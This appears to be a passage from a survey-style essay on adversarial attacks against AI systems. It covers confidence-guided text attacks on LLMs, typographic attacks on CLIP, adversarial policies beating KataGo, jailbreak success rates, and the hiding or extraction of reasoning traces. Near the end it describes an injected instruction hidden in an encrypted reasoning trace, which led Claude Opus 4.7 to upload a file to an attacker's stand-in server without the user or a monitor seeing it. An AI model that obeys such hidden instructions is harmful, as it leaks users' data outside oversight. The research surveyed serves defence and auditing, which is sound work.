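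### Asking the model how sure it is

A language model can also state its confidence in words when asked. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) tests whether these statements are enough to guide an attack when the attacker has only black-box access and cannot see the model's probabilities.

The attacker asks the model for several guesses at the right label, then for its confidence in each guess on a five-step scale. A formula combines the replies into one score per label. The attacker picks up to five words at random and replaces them with synonyms, keeping a replacement only if it lowers the score for the model's current answer. An automatic check rejects any text whose meaning differs too much from the original.

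In the main tests, two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, classified film reviews, sorted news stories by topic, and answered yes-or-no questions that take some reasoning. Formento and colleagues compared their attack with TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, which use only the model's answers. Both start by changing many words at once to get a wrong answer, then try to bring the text closer to the original while keeping the answer wrong. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that each attack changed, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

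| Model | Task | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | Confidence-guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Film reviews | 8.4% (171) | 9.7% (83) | 19.7% (26) |
| Llama | News topics | 19.4% (100) | 26.7% (153) | 30.7% (42) |
| Llama | Yes-or-no questions | 24.7% (52) | 29.7% (20) | 45.7% (11) |
| Mistral | Film reviews | 16.1% (184) | 14.1% (73) | 17.9% (25) |
| Mistral | News topics | 26.4% (77) | 20.0% (159) | 38.3% (43) |
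| Mistral | Yes-or-no questions | 26.2% (46) | 31.0% (21) | 39.3% (11) |

A third rival, which simply asked the model to reword the text up to twenty times, never succeeded more than 3.6% of the time.

The guided attack did better in all six rows of the table, though only narrowly on film reviews with Mistral. Its saving in queries is less clear than the table suggests, because the counts leave out failed attempts. Over all attempts on film reviews with Llama, the guided attack averaged 22 queries and SSPAttack 11, probably because SSPAttack stops early when its first heavy rewrite fails. But the guided attack succeeded about twice as often, so the two used roughly the same number of queries per success. On yes-or-no questions with Llama, the guided attack used about a third fewer queries per success.

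This attacker only needs to know which way the AI's confidence moved, whereas the ticket seller in the first section needed to know its credence almost exactly. On the yes-or-no questions, Llama's stated confidence was poor at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, scoring 0.66 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.97 on film reviews, yet the attack worked best on the yes-or-no questions. Llama got only about 60% of those right before the attack, so many of its correct answers were probably easy to turn into wrong ones.

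The altered texts would not always fool a person. In one football story, "miss" was replaced with "senorita", so a player was due to "senorita" a match, and the automatic check let this through. Some of the successful attacks therefore show that the model handles garbled English badly. Such obvious errors are less of an obstacle to an attack when nobody reads the input before the model does.

Chen, Tang and Chen (2025) observe in *Exploiting Prompt-induced Confidence for Black-Box Attacks on LLMs* that a model's stated confidence also depends on how the request is phrased. Telling the model to check its facts first, for example, can change its confidence without changing its answer. They collect the model's stated confidence under several phrasings, use it to find the words that most affect the answer, and attack those words. Their success rates ranged from 30% to 77% and were higher in every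 case than those of Formento and colleagues on the same models and tasks. The largest gain was on yes-or-no questions put to Mistral, where the success rate rose from 39.3% to 75.7%.

The new attack also alters the text in a second way, by having a language model fill in blanked-out words. Chen and colleagues report the two changes together, so the wider choice of edits may explain as much of the extra success as the confidence figures do. Results on two other small models were mixed, ranging from 12% for Gemma on yes-or-no questions to 44% for the same model on news stories.

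### When the confidence figure is the target

An attacker may try to change how sure a model sounds without changing its answer. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tests attacks that try to lower the model's stated confidence on medical exam questions, questions about common misconceptions, and yes-or-no questions. The attacks also use that stated confidence as a guide.

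One attack replaces, swaps or deletes words at random and keeps the edits that lower the model's stated confidence. Across Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, it lowered confidence on 42.5% of questions, by an average of 17.6 percentage points on those questions. It also changed 42% of the initially correct answers. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since deleting a word can alter a question's meaning, although the researchers rejected edits that moved the text too far from the original.

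Another attack adds a fixed string of twenty words to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The researchers evolved the string over many rounds by recombining the candidates that lowered confidence most. In one setting, Llama-3-8B's average confidence fell by 29.5 points. Across all settings, confidence fell by an average of 10.3 points for Llama but only 1.6 for GPT-3.5. A random string of words about uncertainty had almost no effect on either model. Editing the system prompt requires much more access than sending questions, but the string then affects every later user.

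An attack can harm someone other than the person who sends the altered text. Obadinma and Zhu imagine a lawyer who uses a model to find relevant past cases and reads only those above a certain confidence. An adversary who tampers with the database of cases can lower the model's confidence in a relevant case below that threshold. The model still labels the case relevant, but the lawyer never opens it. If a hospital sends uncertain diagnoses to a doctor, an attacker could overload the doctor with cases that need no review.

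An attack that raises a model's stated confidence could do more damage than one that lowers it, because a wrong diagnosis given with high confidence would skip the review. Obadinma and Zhu tested only attacks that lower confidence. They expect attacks that raise it to change it less, because models already state high confidence most of the time. Even when the researchers deleted most of the words in a question, average confidence changed by no more than 15 points. Stated confidence that changes so little is a weak safeguard even without an attack.

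Two of the usual defences also changed the model's stated confidence on prompts that contained no attack. Rewording each prompt before it reached the model changed the stated confidence in 34–92% of cases, and running the model on randomly altered copies of the prompt changed it in at least 71%. Filters meant to catch suspicious text missed most of the attacks.

### Rounding or withholding the score

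Rounding the confidence figures is a milder defence. If the film review service rounded to the nearest 10%, the first four figures in the invented example would all be 90%, and the attacker would miss the useful second change. The large drop at the fourth word would probably still show. Honest users would lose little. A clinic that checks every case below 80% would overlook one at 76%, which rounds to 80%, but it could raise its threshold.

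Formento and colleagues came close to testing this when they replaced their combined score with a single number that the model gave for its confidence. Against Llama, the attack's success rate fell from 19.7% to 16.7% on film reviews and from 45.7% to 25.9% on yes-or-no questions, where SSPAttack did better without using any score. They attribute the weaker results to the coarser feedback. However, the wording of the request changed along with the score, so rounding alone might have a smaller effect.

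Withholding the score completely hurts users more, because a doctor who sees only a diagnosis can't tell which cases need a second look. Formento and colleagues also doubt that blocking confidence statements, or deliberately making them inaccurate, is realistic when so many developers want models to express uncertainty. An attacker who can't see the score still has at least two substitutes for it.

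The first way to estimate a model's confidence without a stated score is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If a model set to vary its replies says "positive" 18 times out of 20, the attacker can estimate its confidence at about 90%. Formento and colleagues found that 20 repeated answers gave estimates about as good as stated confidence, but they consider the method impractical for attacks because every small change to the text then takes 20 queries. In that case, withholding the score would increase the number of queries an attacker needs.

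An attacker can ask a model to compare two inputs instead of rating its confidence in each. Zhang and colleagues first asked an image-reading model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to rate its confidence as they gradually altered a picture. It nearly always replied 0, 5 or 95, which is coarser than most providers would round. They then showed it two versions of the picture and asked which looked less like the object. These replies followed the model's internal scores well enough to guide a search. Most of the errors were missed improvements, which only slowed the search down.

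They tested this on 57 photographs that every model had identified correctly, with a limit of 1,000 queries per photograph. Comparisons alone fooled GPT-5 mini on 35.1% of the photographs and Claude Opus 4 on 26.3%. Altered pictures prepared on surrogate models fooled GPT-5 mini 71.9% of the time and Opus 4 31.6%. Using comparisons to refine the surrogate pictures raised the rates to 80.7% and 64.9%, so feedback from a service that publishes no probabilities roughly doubled the attacker's success against Opus 4.

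An operator can prevent such comparisons if outsiders can't write their own questions. A bank that runs loan applications through a model can return "approved" or "refused" and show the exact confidence only to its staff. Attackers would then have to use surrogates or methods such as SSPAttack, which would have cut their success by between a tenth and a half in the tests on Llama and Mistral. A public chatbot can't be protected this way, because its users can ask it anything.

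Formento et al. and Zhang et al. both suggest detecting an attacker's search by watching for a run of nearly identical inputs, perhaps with falling confidence. This would still let someone who asks once see the score. But the successful attacks on text needed only 11 to 43 queries on average, few enough to spread over several accounts, and a student redrafting an essay might produce a similar pattern.

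### Larger models and other tasks

A more capable model may judge its own confidence more accurately, which gives an attacker a clearer signal, but it is also harder to mislead with a few changed words. Zhang and colleagues stress the first effect and conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. Their results for the Qwen family fit this conclusion, with attacks using only comparisons succeeding on 5.3%, 21.0% and 47.4% of photographs as the models get larger. The smallest Qwen model chose the first picture every time. In the Llama family, however, the attack succeeded on only one more photograph out of 57 against the larger model. The Claude models don't show the pattern, since Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, was easier to fool than Opus 4.

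The second effect seems stronger on text. Formento and colleagues allowed twenty synonyms per word when they attacked GPT-4o, and the guided attack still succeeded less often than it had against Llama.

| Task | SSPAttack on GPT-4o | Confidence-guided attack | Guided attack with a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.3% | 14.6% | 28.4% |
| News topics | 1.1% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 20.0% | 29.7% | 36.8% |

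The stated confidence still added 8 to 10 percentage points to the success rate on each task. The wider search, which tried up to fifty synonyms per word, did better still, but on news stories it took an average of 412 queries per success. The leading models of late 2026 are several generations beyond GPT-4o and Opus 4, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed today. Models are unlikely to have become worse at comparing two inputs, the ability that the cheapest substitute for a score relies on.

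The type of task may limit the results more than the size of the model does. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so the attacker knows which score to lower and when to stop. An agent that writes a report or negotiates a contract has no single answer for the attacker to change, and Formento and colleagues leave open-ended answers to later work. The findings apply most directly to systems that approve loans, screen posts or sort medical cases, where even a very large model must choose one of a few fixed answers.

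## Attacks built from a view inside the network: image recognition and Go

The attackers in the last section searched for wrong answers by trial and error, without needing to know why the model gave them. Someone who understands a network's internals may be able to predict a weakness and design an input that exploits it. Researchers at OpenAI did this in 2021 with CLIP, an image-recognition model. A year later, another team beat the Go program KataGo with less access. They could query its network but not look inside it.

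### From a neuron to a written label

CLIP learned from pictures and captions on the internet. It has one network for images and another for text, and it can classify a picture by finding the written label that fits it best. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined single units, or neurons, near the end of the image network. This is interpretability research, which studies what a network's internals represent and why it acts as it does. For each neuron, they looked at the images that activated it most, generated new images to activate it further, and tested it on pictures of English words. They could say what 76% of a sample of 50 neurons responded to.

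Some neurons responded to one subject in several forms. A "Spider-Man" neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the comic-book hero, and an image of the word "spider". Another responded to piggy banks, dollar signs, and words such as "price" and "cheap".

If the piggy-bank neuron's activity counts as evidence for a piggy bank, and dollar signs activate the neuron, then writing dollar signs on a photograph of a dog should push the network's answer from "dog" towards "piggy bank". It did, and the researchers called this a typographic attack.

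To measure how often such attacks work, the researchers printed a piece of text at the same eight places on each of 1,000 photographs. Before the text was added, a simple classifier that used CLIP's activations labelled 74.2% of the photographs correctly. The table shows how often the added text made the target class the top answer.

| Added text | Target class | How the researchers found the text | Success rate |
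|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | Inspecting neurons | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | Trying out class names | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | Inspecting neurons | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | Inspecting neurons | 36.4% |

The text changed only 7–8% of the pixels. Inspecting the neurons produced some words that a person might not have tried, such as "meow". But "shark" came from a brute-force search through the class names, which an outsider could have run. Each text had a different target, so the success rates can't show which method finds better attacks.

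The idea for the attack came partly from observing CLIP's behavior. According to the paper's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. He proposed the attack after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images. Examining the neurons then showed why the attack worked and which words to try.

Using the attack requires no access to the model. In one demonstration, Goh and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on household objects, which they remark even a six-year-old could do. Once they had published the weakness, hiding CLIP's weights would have done little to stop people from using it. OpenAI released the weights of two CLIP models and a catalogue of neurons so that others could look for further problems.

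### Switching off the parts that read

Defenders have since used the same kind of inspection to weaken the attack. Later versions of CLIP use attention heads, components that select which parts of a picture contribute to the network's summary of it. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained probes on every layer of such models, using pictures with a misleading word printed on them. Information about the object built up gradually from layer to layer, while information about the word appeared suddenly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, a probe could identify the word more than 99% of the time.

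The researchers then ranked the heads by how much of their attention went to the parts of a picture containing text. They switched off the highest-ranked heads one at a time, leaving each one off if this improved accuracy on the attacked pictures. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures could fall by a full percentage point, and never needed to switch off more than 10.1% of the heads. On one standard set of attacked pictures, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points, depending on the model.

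Hufe and colleagues also tested a model that uses CLIP to detect skin cancer. Misleading text lowered its accuracy by up to 22 points, and switching off the reading heads restored up to 19.3 points. In three of four data sets, switching them off also made the model more accurate on unaltered pictures. A skin-cancer classifier loses nothing useful this way because it doesn't need to read, but a model that has to understand signs or documents would lose an ability it needs.

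In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the reading heads without using human-labelled pictures. Across five CLIP models with no protection, average accuracy was 81.5% on ordinary pictures and about 53% on four sets of attacked ones. An older defence that learns from labelled examples, without locating the heads, raised accuracy on the attacked pictures to about 67%. Switching off the heads raised it to about 75% but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1 point. A variant that switches off a head only when its output is unusually strong reached about 72% on attacked pictures and lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by 0.2 points.

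These results come from fixed collections of attacked pictures that were not designed to defeat the new defences. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use their findings to craft images that draw more attention from the reading heads. They did not test attacks adapted to their defence, arguing that printed text can't be optimised with gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output. But an attacker doesn't need gradients. The attackers who swapped synonyms in film reviews worked without them, and someone could similarly try different words, sizes and positions on a protected copy of CLIP and keep whatever works.

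### The ring that KataGo misjudged

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, competing to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network takes a position and returns probabilities for the next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo then searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

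Wang and colleagues had what they call grey-box access. They could give the network any position and read its output, but they didn't use its weights or gradients. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. A Go program that trains against itself uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies, but the adversary used KataGo's network. It learned only from its own moves. Because it began with random weights and would have lost every game to a strong opponent, it first played an early version of KataGo. As it improved, it moved on to later versions, then to versions that searched further ahead. This progression was possible because KataGo's developer had published its whole training history.

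The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Its training took 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the same adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers then repeated the training against the patched program. The new adversary, which took 14% as much computing power to train as KataGo, won every game when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where each move takes over an hour even on expensive home hardware. Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs.

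The adversary lures KataGo into building a group of stones that closes into a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The estimate is fully readable, but someone watching it for signs of trouble would have almost no warning. The adversary needs accurate predictions of KataGo's moves, which it gets from KataGo's own network.

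KataGo learned by playing against itself, and ring-shaped groups rarely arise in such games. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an announcement of later research on these attacks, KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains that rings also come in an enormous number of variants, which differ in size, in the stones they enclose, and in how many free points each group has left. What KataGo learns about other fights between large groups doesn't carry over well enough to these cases. More search doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows games in which KataGo missed the right move even after a billion visits.

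The researchers looked inside the network only to understand an attack that already worked. They compared its activations on two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in only one of them. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (groups of activations) differed sharply. Additional training on ring positions changed the same channels, which suggests they are connected to the error.

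### Repeating the attack without a computer

One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the ring strategy unaided. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone outside the team ran on a public server, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent.

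The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not practised on. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, because it was still predicting their moves with KataGo's network. People could adapt the strategy more easily, and have since used it to beat both programs and FineArt, a closed-source program from the Chinese company Tencent. An attacker therefore needed access only to find the flaw, and keeping FineArt's code private did not protect it from a flaw it shared with a public program.

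### Defences that failed against new adversaries

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions in which a ring was forming to start 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, a KataGo network using only 32 visits won all 50 of its test games against the original adversary. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network when the network used 4,096 visits.

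Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued with more examples. The second was nine rounds of alternately training KataGo to resist the latest adversary and the adversary to beat the latest KataGo. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this design might lead it to judge groups by a local rule that fails on large rings.

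All three defences did well against the original adversary. For example, it beat the transformer program in only 2.5% of games. The table shows how newly trained adversaries performed.

| Defence | Visits per move by the defended program | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
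| Nine-round arms race | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% result came from a different weakness. The adversary set up a position in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then couldn't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. More search corrects this mistake fairly easily. The other adversaries in the table all used rings, but in shapes and surroundings that the defended programs had not learned to handle. Human players find the variants about equally difficult.

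The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the arms-race program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing power. But the attacker has an advantage, because it needs only one variant that the defender can't handle.

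This makes later claims of progress hard to assess. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined transformer and convolutional layers in one network. Using 24 of Wang and colleagues' recorded games, they estimated that the ring attack would succeed 23.91% of the time, against 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. But they did not train a new adversary against their network, and the programs that Tseng and colleagues tested had also looked safe before new adversaries were trained against them.

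KataGo itself has since moved to transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new network reads complicated fights more accurately. Those fights could include some rings, but the earlier transformer program's results are a reason not to assume that the weakness is gone.

Go is a zero-sum game, so the minimax theorem from the first section applies. A program that played perfectly would lose nothing by letting an adversary consult its network. KataGo's policy is far from perfect, even though no human can beat it in ordinary play. Access to the network allowed the adversary to find its weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could update itself while adversaries try to exploit it. An adversary trained on a frozen copy would then be relying on an outdated policy.

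### Attackers with and without the weights

These two cases make it difficult to tell how much inside access helps an attacker. The CLIP researchers had complete access but could have found some of their attacks from outside, and the KataGo researchers succeeded using only queries. A better test is to attack the same model with and without inside access.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports such a test on a language model's safeguards, the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Two black-box attacks wrote prompts that a person could read, and a third, white-box attack used the model's gradients. The researchers ran all three on the original model and on two versions with added defences. One version was made with an earlier method, Self-RedTeam, and the other with the paper's own method, AdvGame, which trains an attacking model and a defending model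 against each other. The table shows how often each attack got past the safeguards.

| Model | First black-box attack | Second black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

On the original model, the white-box attack's success rate was 13 to 17 percentage points higher than those of the two black-box attacks. AdvGame lowered all three rates, but the white-box attack still succeeded at least two and a half times as often as either black-box attack. AdvGame's designers were mainly concerned with readable prompts, which may be why it reduced the black-box rates so much more.

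The order was reversed for Self-RedTeam. This particular use of gradients worked poorly on that model, succeeding 23.4% of the time. Having the weights was still not a disadvantage, because someone who has them can also run the black-box attacks and would succeed at least 40.3% of the time by choosing the better attack.

None of the three attacks used findings from interpretability. Gradients show an attacker which small changes to the input will help, but they don't explain what the model represents or why it fails. The comparison is therefore some evidence about the danger of releasing a model's weights, but much weaker evidence about the danger of publishing a readable account of its beliefs. The CLIP case suggests that such an account can spread further, because people can use it without technical skill.

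### The auditors' case for looking inside

The inspection that led to the typographic attack also revealed faults unrelated to attacks. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, and another that responded both to dark-skinned people and to gorillas. OpenAI suggests that interpretability tools could help developers find such associations before they cause harm. A tester who couldn't see inside the network could have found them too, but only by thinking of the right pictures to try.

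*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to see more than a system's outputs. With internal access, an auditor can run stronger attacks, study what the network represents, and retrain a copy to look for hidden or suppressed abilities. The white-box results for AdvGame support the claim about stronger attacks. An auditor using only the two black-box attacks would have reported a failure rate of at most 10%, but a third, white-box attack succeeded 25.3% of the time.

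*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor should have more. It notes that outputs are direct evidence of how a system will behave, whatever is happening inside it, and that black-box access avoids some of the risks of giving auditors more. The KataGo attack shows how much an auditor can learn from queries alone, but it took the equivalent of more than 2,200 days of computing on one high-end graphics processor. KataGo had been public for about three years by then, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before.

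These positions are compatible, since a minimum may not be enough for every purpose. Internal access has so far been most valuable for repairs. Hufe and colleagues and Liu and colleagues had to locate CLIP's reading heads before they could switch them off, while the attackers needed only a pen. In KataGo, the researchers found the channels connected with the error but did not use this finding to fix it, and the defences that others tried relied on retraining or a new architecture.

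An auditor with internal access also has to decide when to publish what it finds. Telling only the developer at first protects users if the developer can fix the flaw before publication. Wang and colleagues gave game records to KataGo's developer for use in training. By 2024, even repeated rounds of training on the attack had not produced a fix that withstood a new adversary, so a few months of secrecy would only have postponed the problem.

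## Showing or hiding a model's reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and after

Researchers needed special tools and access to the network to read CLIP's neurons, but a language model's reasoning trace takes no more skill to read than an email. A developer that displays the trace shows it to customers, auditors, competitors and attackers. Anthropic displayed it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but by the summer of 2026 it was showing users of its newer models only a summary of the reasoning.

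### The decision in February 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an extended thinking mode, in which it spends more time on a question before answering. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) announced that users would see this thinking in raw form, and gave three reasons. People could check the model's answers more easily and decide how far to trust them. Alignment researchers would also benefit, since Anthropic had already used contradictions between a model's thinking and its answers to look for deception. Finally, the thinking was interesting, and some of Anthropic's researchers with backgrounds in mathematics and physics found it eerily similar to their own way of working through hard problems.

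Anthropic also described drawbacks of showing the thinking. It had not trained the model to give its thinking the friendly character of its answers, because it wanted the model to be free to think whatever it needed to. Users might therefore find the thinking cold, and some of it would be wrong or poorly thought out. Anthropic could not be sure that the thinking showed why the model gave its answer. Its results so far suggested that models very often base their decisions on factors they don't mention, so it would not rely on reading the thinking to make a strong argument that a model is safe.

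Anthropic listed its security concerns last. Malicious users might study the trace to plan better jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Anthropic also raised a possibility it called much more speculative. A model that learned in training that others would see its thoughts might start to think less predictably or hide some of its thoughts.

From the start, Anthropic encrypted any part of the thinking that contained potentially harmful material on subjects such as weapons or cyber attacks, and showed the user a notice in its place. It expected to do this rarely. The model could still use the hidden material to reach a harmless answer. Anthropic called the visible thinking a research preview and said it would reconsider whether to show thinking in later models, which would pose more risk if something went wrong.

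### What users see now, and why

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all stopped sending readable reasoning traces to developers who use their models. Developers instead get an encrypted copy of the trace, which they can store but not read, and sometimes a summary. The summaries leave out a lot. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) found that summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini were typically about a quarter as long as the full reasoning.

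One reason to hide traces is to prevent copying. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, and written reasoning is much better training material than answers alone. In February 2026, Anthropic accused several competing labs of large-scale distillation, according to Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov. According to *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), Google and OpenAI have also reported attempts to distill their models, and the three companies' reports include efforts to make models reveal their reasoning.

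The companies also have security reasons. In its announcement, Anthropic cited jailbreak planning and harmful content. According to Lu and colleagues, OpenAI has treated the hidden trace as something to monitor rather than show to users. Panfilov and colleagues attribute both motives to all three companies, and say the security concern is that a trace can contain harmful information and clues to how a model decides what to refuse.

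The two motives have different implications for whether readable beliefs help an adversary. A competitor can copy a model's reasoning without fooling the model or changing how it behaves. The company loses an advantage, but the competitor hasn't exploited its model in the sense used here. The motives still overlap a little, because an attacker could use the copy as a stand-in for the original when preparing attacks.

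### Does a visible trace help attackers?

Researchers have shown attacks that use a model's visible safety reasoning to get past its safeguards. But Zhao, Fu and colleagues found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) that an attack that didn't use such reasoning did better on all four models in one comparison.

The two attacks differ in more than their use of the visible reasoning, so comparing them doesn't show how much that reasoning helped the attacker. That would require running the same attack with and without the trace. The comparison does suggest that a company that only hid its traces would still be exposed to the more effective attack.

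Attackers may also find what they want in the reasoning trace itself. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested open reasoning models with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Some tests hid an unwanted instruction in a document the model had to read, some tried to get the model to reveal a secret from its own instructions, and some asked for harmful help.

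When Wu and colleagues judged only the final answers, longer reasoning helped or made little difference. QwQ-32B, for example, ignored about 35% of hidden instructions with the shortest reasoning and about 75% with the longest. When they judged the reasoning traces instead, longer reasoning made results worse in all three kinds of test. R1-Qwen-14B's success rate against hidden instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%.

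Part of this is arithmetic. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the probability that a trace of L tokens reveals something is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If p is one in 10,000, the chance of revealing something is about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. The risk per token isn't constant in real models, but extending a trace can't reduce what it has already revealed.

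Wu and colleagues stress that the practical meaning of this depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who plants an instruction in a document mostly wants to change what the model ends up doing, and gains little if the model only mentions the instruction while thinking. But a password that appears in a visible trace has leaked, whatever the answer contains. The experiment measured what information traces reveal, but did not test whether reading them helps people write better jailbreaks, which was the worry Anthropic had named.

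Panfilov and colleagues explain why developers tend not to train models to keep harmful material out of their reasoning. A model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to produce it whatever the model is doing, and the reasoning trace then loses its value for catching misbehaviour. Publishing the trace puts a company under pressure to clean it up. That is perhaps the best security argument for hiding the trace, and it rests more on the needs of overseers than on anything attackers have done.

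The case for hiding a model's reasoning is simpler when the other side in a negotiation could read it. A buyer's agent would probably mention its price limit while working out an offer, and a seller who could read that reasoning would learn the limit without having to infer it.

### Recovering reasoning that companies hide

Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to copy but doesn't prevent copying. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov reconstructed plausible reasoning for GPT-5.4 mini from its answers and summaries. A small Llama model trained on the reconstructions solved 52.4% of a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 16.4% when trained directly on the answers and summaries.

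They also tried the method on DeepSeek-R1, whose real traces are public. On a measure of how many words the reconstructions shared with the real traces, they scored 53 out of 100 with a summary and 49 with only the answer. By this measure, withholding summaries would have made little difference, although the researchers think the measure understates how much summaries help. A reconstruction can be good training material without matching the real reasoning, so an outsider can copy a model successfully without learning what it was considering.

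Lu and colleagues used prompts alone to get models to write out their reasoning in their visible answers. They tested only open models because the big companies' terms restrict this kind of extraction. This also let them compare the visible text with the model's internal trace. The overlap scored 0.48 on a scale where 1 is identical, compared with 0.13 when they simply asked the model to repeat its reasoning. Other models trained on the visible text reached 96.7% of the performance of those trained on the internal traces.

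In September 2026, Luo, Ren and colleagues reported in *Capable yet Parsimonious* that they had extracted reasoning-like text from leading commercial models. To test whether this text helped the models solve problems, they compared each model's accuracy with reasoning switched off, with its normal hidden reasoning, and with the extracted text as its workspace. The table gives the results on 80 competition mathematics problems.

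| Model | Reasoning switched off | Normal hidden reasoning | Reasoning in the extracted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.5% | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0% | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not available | 97.5% | 93.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy could hardly have risen from 25% to 91% if the text hadn't helped it reach its answers. But the models wrote this text in place of their hidden reasoning, so it may differ from what they would otherwise have thought. Astra's reasoning can't be switched off completely, so some of its accuracy may have come from steps that stayed hidden.

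Panfilov and colleagues recovered the hidden traces themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave customers encrypted copies of the traces, and in August 2026 the researchers disclosed a flaw in how the companies handled those copies that let an ordinary customer read them. On most of 120 programming problems, the length of the recovered text closely matched the amount of reasoning the company had reported. This is good evidence that the text was complete, but it doesn't prove that every word was right. The researchers estimated that reading 10,000 traces would cost about $720.

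The flaw also exposed other people's traces. Software developers often publish records of their work with AI agents, and these records include the encrypted reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues examined 6,708 of them and found at least one sensitive item in the hidden reasoning of 4.9%. Records from real users, rather than benchmark tests, contained 62 access keys for online services, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Some of what they recovered appeared nowhere in the visible conversation, so a user who had removed every secret from the text could still have published one without being able to tell.

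Encryption also gave attackers a place to hide instructions. In one test, researchers tampered with a long research session. When Claude Opus 4.7 resumed it, the model repeatedly uploaded a file to a server standing in for the attacker's. Neither the user nor a monitor reading the visible conversation could have seen the instruction to upload it.

The companies blocked these attacks after the researchers reported them. All three acknowledged receiving the report, and the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks, though they do not describe what the companies changed. The researchers' own proposals include keeping traces on the company's servers and tying each encrypted trace to one user and one conversation. Matthew Green had reported a related weakness earlier, in May 2026, and by his account the companies did not accept that it had security implications.

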